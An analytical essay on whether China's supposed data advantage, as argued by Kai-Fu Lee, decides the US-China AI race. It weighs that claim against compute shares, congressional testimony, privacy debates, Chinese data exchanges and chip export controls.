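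Roach's forecast has held up badly. Chinese companies have since made some of the most popular open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025) describes a study by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open models' share of the text it handled rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent at its peak in 2025, averaging 13 percent for the year. Popularity partly reflects price, and the study covers only OpenRouter's traffic. But so many people wouldn't have switched to models that censorship had crippled.

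One likely reason is that Chinese developers can download English web pages as easily as Americans can. Censors also rarely object to text about programming or chemistry. Roach may still be right that censorship weakens Chinese models on history and politics, but he predicted a much broader handicap.

The success of these models gives little support to Lee's data argument either, because they didn't need ten times America's data. It better fits his other premise, that methods spread quickly and good engineers can apply them. But the first great success with language models was American, and ChatGPT looks a lot like the new breakthrough that Lee said would undermine his forecast.

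### Data or computing power

American companies still make the most capable models, and computing power explains this better than data does. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), former Pentagon official Colin Kahl estimated that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* puts the shares at 75 and 15 percent. By these estimates, American companies have five to seven times as much computing power as Chinese companies, and developers need it for every model, whatever its use.

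Chinese engineers at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July described the same shortage (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). They put Huawei's AI chips roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Chinese laboratories still trained their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they reached through partners abroad.

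A developer with enough computing power can also make up for missing data by having models generate new training examples. Extra data can't make up for a shortage of chips in the same way. Sheehan anticipated this use of computing power in 2019, citing AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. He thought that if such methods spread, data would matter less and chips more.

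Data still matters. The Next Web attributes part of China's gap to the shortage of text, and notes that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, bought and scanned millions of physical books. The national totals may also exaggerate the importance of computing power, because Kahl judged the best Chinese models only marginally worse for many practical jobs despite a sevenfold deficit. Chinese developers have presumably made up some of the difference through efficiency.

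The chip shortage doesn't strictly refute Lee, because his comparison assumed that both sides had enough computing power. But his forecast for China depended on that comparison, and American export controls have made the comparison much less relevant to the actual contest.

### Lee since 2023

Lee doesn't seem to have replied to Ding directly, but he has qualified his case. He told a former colleague, "I certainly stand by the point that data is the new oil" (Evdaimon 2023, *AI Superpowers*). But he added that China's internet giants could no longer do whatever they wanted, because regulators had reined them in and a new privacy law protected consumers. He still thought health data was easier to gather in China.

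Lee was fairly relaxed about chips. He said a company that couldn't buy the best ones could usually get much the same result from a larger number of weaker ones, unless it needed the answer at once. He had invested in 12 Chinese semiconductor companies, which gave him some reason to hope this was true. He had also just founded 01.AI, which builds language models, and he later called making do with Chinese chips "not fun", according to The Wire China. In January 2025 he predicted that China would "shine again in apps" that year because Chinese teams were good at fitting products to markets. They could have that skill without any lead in data.

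Lee's original argument looks strongest in healthcare. One Chinese firm told Graylin that it had free access to data on roughly 300 million patients a year, with complete records and more than 4,000 types of test. Graylin knew of nothing comparable in the United States or the European Union and called data "the most underrated asymmetry" between China and America. But this is the firm's own account, and the medical results presented in Shanghai came from a much smaller dataset. A hospital there had followed 150,000 people for 15 years and built a model to predict serious heart trouble. When comparing a person who later developed it with one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher risk about 78 percent of the time.

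Ran Guo, who reported from the same conference, heard that the main obstacle to using such data was combining it, because organisations store and label their records differently and companies are reluctant to share valuable records. Guo also found that many medical AI companies preferred specialised tools to general medical models, since a tool that reads one kind of scan can be sold as part of the scanner. Data that helps with only one task is enough for such a tool.

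## How the data claim entered talk of an AI race

Lee's data argument was about companies. A lender with more loans on record, for example, builds a better model and takes customers from its rivals. Writers on national security soon turned his argument into one about which country would be more powerful. A clear example is a 2019 essay by Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of international relations best known for arguing that China's rise could lead to war with America.

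### Graham Allison's alarm

In *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, published in The National Interest, Allison predicted that America would keep a narrow lead in AI for about five years before China quickly passed it. He drew on *AI Superpowers* for his account of China's rise, and Lee had shown him around Beijing's technology district. Allison repeated the 50-to-1 ratio for phone payments and called China "the Saudi Arabia of the twenty-first century's most valuable commodity". He wrote that if the next decade was one of implementation, "the overwhelming competitive advantage is quantity of quality data", and that China had more of it. Like Lee, he made an exception for new breakthroughs, which would favour the United States.

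Allison himself added the link from commerce to national power. He argued that private firms now develop AI first and that armies adapt their products, so a country whose companies fall behind will eventually have a weaker military. This is plausible for drones, which the US Army had been buying from a Chinese company, but much less so for data. Allison's military examples include drone swarms, AI co-pilots and programs that win strategy games, and he doesn't explain how records of coffee purchases would improve any of them.

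Some of his evidence is also weak. An unnamed venture capitalist told him that Chinese facial-recognition firms had a million times more images than American ones. If the American firms had only a million images, the Chinese firms would need a trillion, or about 700 for every person in China.

Allison offered his advice to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had recently set up to devise an American strategy. He hoped to influence the commission, but his offer is not evidence that he did. Its chairman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had already predicted in 2017 that China would dominate the AI industries by 2030, so he probably did not need Lee or Allison to alarm him.

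Talk of an AI race also predated Lee's book. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the phrase "AI cold war" to a Wired article of October 2018. The Wired article described talk of an AI arms race as pervasive in the American media by midsummer, some weeks before Lee's book appeared. Lee gave people who already believed in a race a reason to think China might win it.

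### Lee's plea for cooperation

Ding, Zwetsloot and colleagues worried about this use of the book soon after it came out. They reported that a Google search for "AI arms race" returned more than 50,000 results in November 2018, compared with fewer than 300 before 2016. They objected to framing AI development as an arms race between states, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Americans who overestimate China, they argued, may rush out accident-prone weapons or unintentionally spread dangerous capabilities.

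Lee didn't want an arms race either. In his last chapter, he argues that talk of one could deprive China and the United States of gains they might share. He writes that the value of AI "lies not in destruction but in creation", and compares international competition in AI to the early export of steam engines and lightbulbs. He worried most about unemployment and inequality, which he thought could lead to political collapse.

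This is consistent with his forecast, because American companies could lose customers to Chinese ones while Americans still benefited from better medicine or cheaper goods. But the reviewers thought his plea was "too little, too late" in a book with that title and tone, and they pointed to The Economist's headline, "In the struggle for AI supremacy, China will prevail". They seem to have been right about how people would read him. It is harder to establish whether the book made any government more aggressive, and the reviewers claimed only that it raised the risk.

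Allison's essay partly supports them, since it presents Lee's data argument as part of an arms race. Yet Allison also asks whether the two countries should try to develop military AI jointly, and he ends by urging them to cooperate where neither can protect itself alone. Like Lee, he makes this appeal after many pages about which country is winning.

### Ding's testimony in 2019

Ding presented his objection in Washington on 7 June 2019, at a hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. Toner and Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, also testified. The hearing is recorded in the commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019).

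In his written testimony, Ding cited Lee's book as an example of hype about Chinese AI. He blamed part of the hype on what he called the "AI abstraction problem", in which people use "AI" for so many different technologies that a claim about who leads in it means very little. He proposed comparing countries by things that can be counted. For military AI, he cited a researcher's count of patents from 2003 to 2015 that mentioned autonomous or unmanned systems, which showed America leading China seven to one. He granted that patents are an imperfect measure because armed forces keep many important systems secret.

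Most of his advice was about American innovation. He suggested that the Defense Department lend money to risky start-ups, as the Energy Department had done. He also wanted companies, universities and hospitals to share research and data analysis, for instance to find drugs for brain disorders.

The written testimony has little about data. Ding discussed it when a commissioner, Michael Wessel, asked about the theft of data sets. Besides repeating his point about simulated driving, Ding questioned whether data sets belong to countries. He gave the example of American researchers who work with Chinese hospitals, who often have access to patient records and publish papers based on them. Wessel asked whether the Chinese government still controlled what the researchers could do with the records, and Ding agreed that it did. His example shows that Americans can learn from Chinese data, but only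 on terms that Beijing can change.

Kania addressed the slogan more directly, saying that China's data advantage "can be exaggerated" and that the value of data depends on the application. She still worried about medicine, because the Chinese genomics company BGI was collecting so much biological data.

### Privacy as a handicap

That same June, Samm Sacks, the analyst of Chinese privacy rules, and a co-author warned that belief in China's data advantage could deter the United States from passing privacy legislation. They feared the argument that if the country with more data wins, a law limiting what American companies may collect helps China. That argument holds only if the data the law would protect is useful for the AI that matters to national power, which Ding denied.

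Allison came close to this reasoning. He listed a culture that values privacy over security and "laws that make it difficult to compile big data sets" among the "headwinds" facing American AI. But he didn't propose changing those laws. He recommended recruiting talent, building on America's existing platforms and cooperating with China where necessary, and he thought America had "rightly chosen not to compete" in using AI to control its citizens.

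He and Heeks report a broader accusation, that technology companies promote talk of an AI cold war to avoid regulation. In one of the papers they review, this appears as a question about whether some of the talk might be intended to disrupt new rules. The accusation is a suspicion about motives and concerns AI regulation in general.

By 2026 the trade-off had reached congressional testimony in a different form. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026) records an April hearing at which Andrew Lohn of CSET discussed the possibility that Congress would relax privacy and copyright rules to help AI developers. He said developers should first have to show that they can protect their technology from Chinese theft. He did not cite China's stock of data as a reason for relaxing the rules.

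None of these cases shows a legislator weakening a privacy bill because China has more data. At the April hearing, speakers mostly used fear of China to argue for protecting Americans' data. Chris Slevin, one of the two commissioners who led the hearing, praised Justice Department limits on transfers of data to foreign adversaries and the Federal Trade Commission's warnings to 13 data brokers. Joseph Lin, who runs a cyber company called Twenty, said that weak privacy endangers American troops. But a ban on selling data to Chinese buyers is much narrower than a general privacy law, because it lets American companies collect as much data as before.

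### "Data dominance"

The April hearing's subtitle was "China's Expanding Strategy for Data Dominance". Slevin said that access to large amounts of good data would play "a determining role" in which country leads the world in technology. Lee had made the same claim about companies rather than countries. Slevin's co-chair, Leland Miller, said that China had built a system to "hoard its own data and systematically vacuum up ours". That June, Miller told a Senate committee in written testimony, *On Chinese Data Dominance and the Weaponization of Data Against American Citizens* (2026), that Beijing treats data as "an instrument of state power".

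Much of what the commissioners described has little to do with training AI. In 2015 hackers took security-clearance and personal records of 22.5 million Americans from the government's personnel office. A spy can use even one of those files to identify or blackmail the person it describes. Ding's objection doesn't apply to this danger, since the files are useful for the thief's purpose. But the theft isn't evidence that China will build better AI, and the phrase "data dominance" makes it easy to confuse the espionage risk with an advantage in AI.

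Cory (2026) told the commission in *Taking a Bigger Byte* that no public evidence settles whether Chinese companies expand abroad to gather data. He thought their motive mattered less than it seems, because Chinese law lets the state demand the data either way.

Staheli (2026), a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, came closest to Lee's own argument in *Taking a Bigger Byte*. She described a loop that starts with cheap open models, which Chinese firms can build into factories, warehouses and robots. These machines record what they do and whether it worked. When a robot drops a part or places it correctly, the outcome labels the example, much as a click labels an advertisement. Developers can then train the next model on the results, and rivals with fewer machines will struggle to collect similar data.

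Staheli claimed "a structural data advantage" for China in areas such as face recognition and vehicle tracking, but allowed that American organisations might together hold more or better data than Chinese ones. She argued that China's advantage is that its government can press companies, universities and agencies to pool their data, while American firms guard theirs as property. Her claim therefore depends on sharing, whereas Lee emphasised quantity. She gave no measurements of how much Chinese organisations share or how much their models improve as a result.

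### A market for data

In August 2026, staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission examined China's data sharing in *The People's Republic of Data*. They wrote that developers of leading models have largely exhausted the open web, so public text no longer gives anyone much of an edge. Data that outsiders can't copy from the web, such as companies' operating records and machine readings, is still scarce. China's policies aim to get that data out of the organisations that hold it.

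One instrument is the data exchange, a government-run marketplace. Companies and agencies list data sets there, buyers compare them, and other firms offer to clean, value or legally vet them. The first opened in Guiyang in 2015. The share of China's data deals made through or registered with an exchange rose from under 5 percent in 2021 to around 20 percent in 2024.

The Shenzhen, Guiyang, Beijing and Shanghai data exchanges together handled about 10 billion yuan in trades in 2023, while estimates of the whole market exceed 200 billion yuan a year. Most organisations still sell data to each other privately. The staff warn that the trading figures are patchy and sometimes contradictory.

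The second instrument is accounting. Suppose a manufacturer spends 10 million yuan collecting and cleaning sensor readings. Under American rules, it deducts the cost from its profit at once and records no asset. Since January 2024, Chinese rules have let it record the data as an asset on its balance sheet, initially at what it cost to produce. This makes the company look richer and lets it try to borrow against the data, but doesn't make the data more useful.

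By December 2025, 136 companies on China's stock markets had recorded data assets worth a total of 3.8 billion yuan, an average of about 28 million yuan (some $4 million) each. Some borrowers also issued securities backed by data. Regulators stopped approving new ones in June 2026, because local governments' financing companies were using them to get around debt limits and the data seemed unlikely to earn much. Lenders can't look up a market price for a hospital's records or a factory's error logs as they can for oil.

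The data on offer is often poor. Exchanges list many duplicates, and 85 percent of the data on open government platforms was incomplete in 2023. The large technology companies are reluctant to take part, partly because they regard their data as a competitive advantage and remember the government's crackdown on them after 2020. The staff therefore expect the most growth outside the traditional digital industries. This growth would leave out much of the consumer data that led Lee to call China the Saudi Arabia of data.

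The staff's version keeps Lee's expectation that China can gain by applying AI widely, and his idea that using a product generates data that improves it. The staff also see China as having an advantage in data about the physical world, though now from factories rather than takeaway orders. Their version keeps Ding's point about data silos and, in effect, his point that data is application-specific, since they expect factory data to help mainly with robots and other industrial systems. It is also an attempt to remedy a weakness Lee had admitted, that Chinese business records are disorganized.

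Staheli seems too confident about pooling, given these findings. The state may be able to compel a company to hand over a particular data set, but it hasn't persuaded the biggest companies to trade data freely. Cory suggests that one reason is conflicting guidance, because China's internet regulator puts security first while its newer data agency is supposed to get data circulating.

### A race without the data claim

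American policy had by then moved towards another resource, advanced chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the government restricted China's access to them under President Biden, partly from concern that the first country to reach human-level AI would dominate permanently. Anthropic made a related case in May 2026 in a paper with two scenarios for 2028. In one, America has a commanding lead, and in the other, China keeps pace and authoritarian governments shape the technology. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that the company considers computing power the critical bottleneck.

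In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding challenged seven of the paper's assumptions, none of which concerns a Chinese lead in data. He again denied that China would adopt AI of similar quality faster than America would. He also doubted that AI systems are purely American or purely Chinese, as he had argued about data sets in 2019. For example, the American start-up Perplexity lets subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

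The disagreement is largely about timing. If AI transforms national power within two years, chip controls can work before China finds a way around them. If it takes ten years or more, as Ding expects from the history of electricity and similar technologies, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls may even speed that up. Ding accepts that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies if it accelerates its own development, but he argues that organisations would still need time to adapt. He cites an OpenAI software project in which three engineers spent their Fridays cleaning up after their AI, which is a small and early example to support a forecast of a decade.
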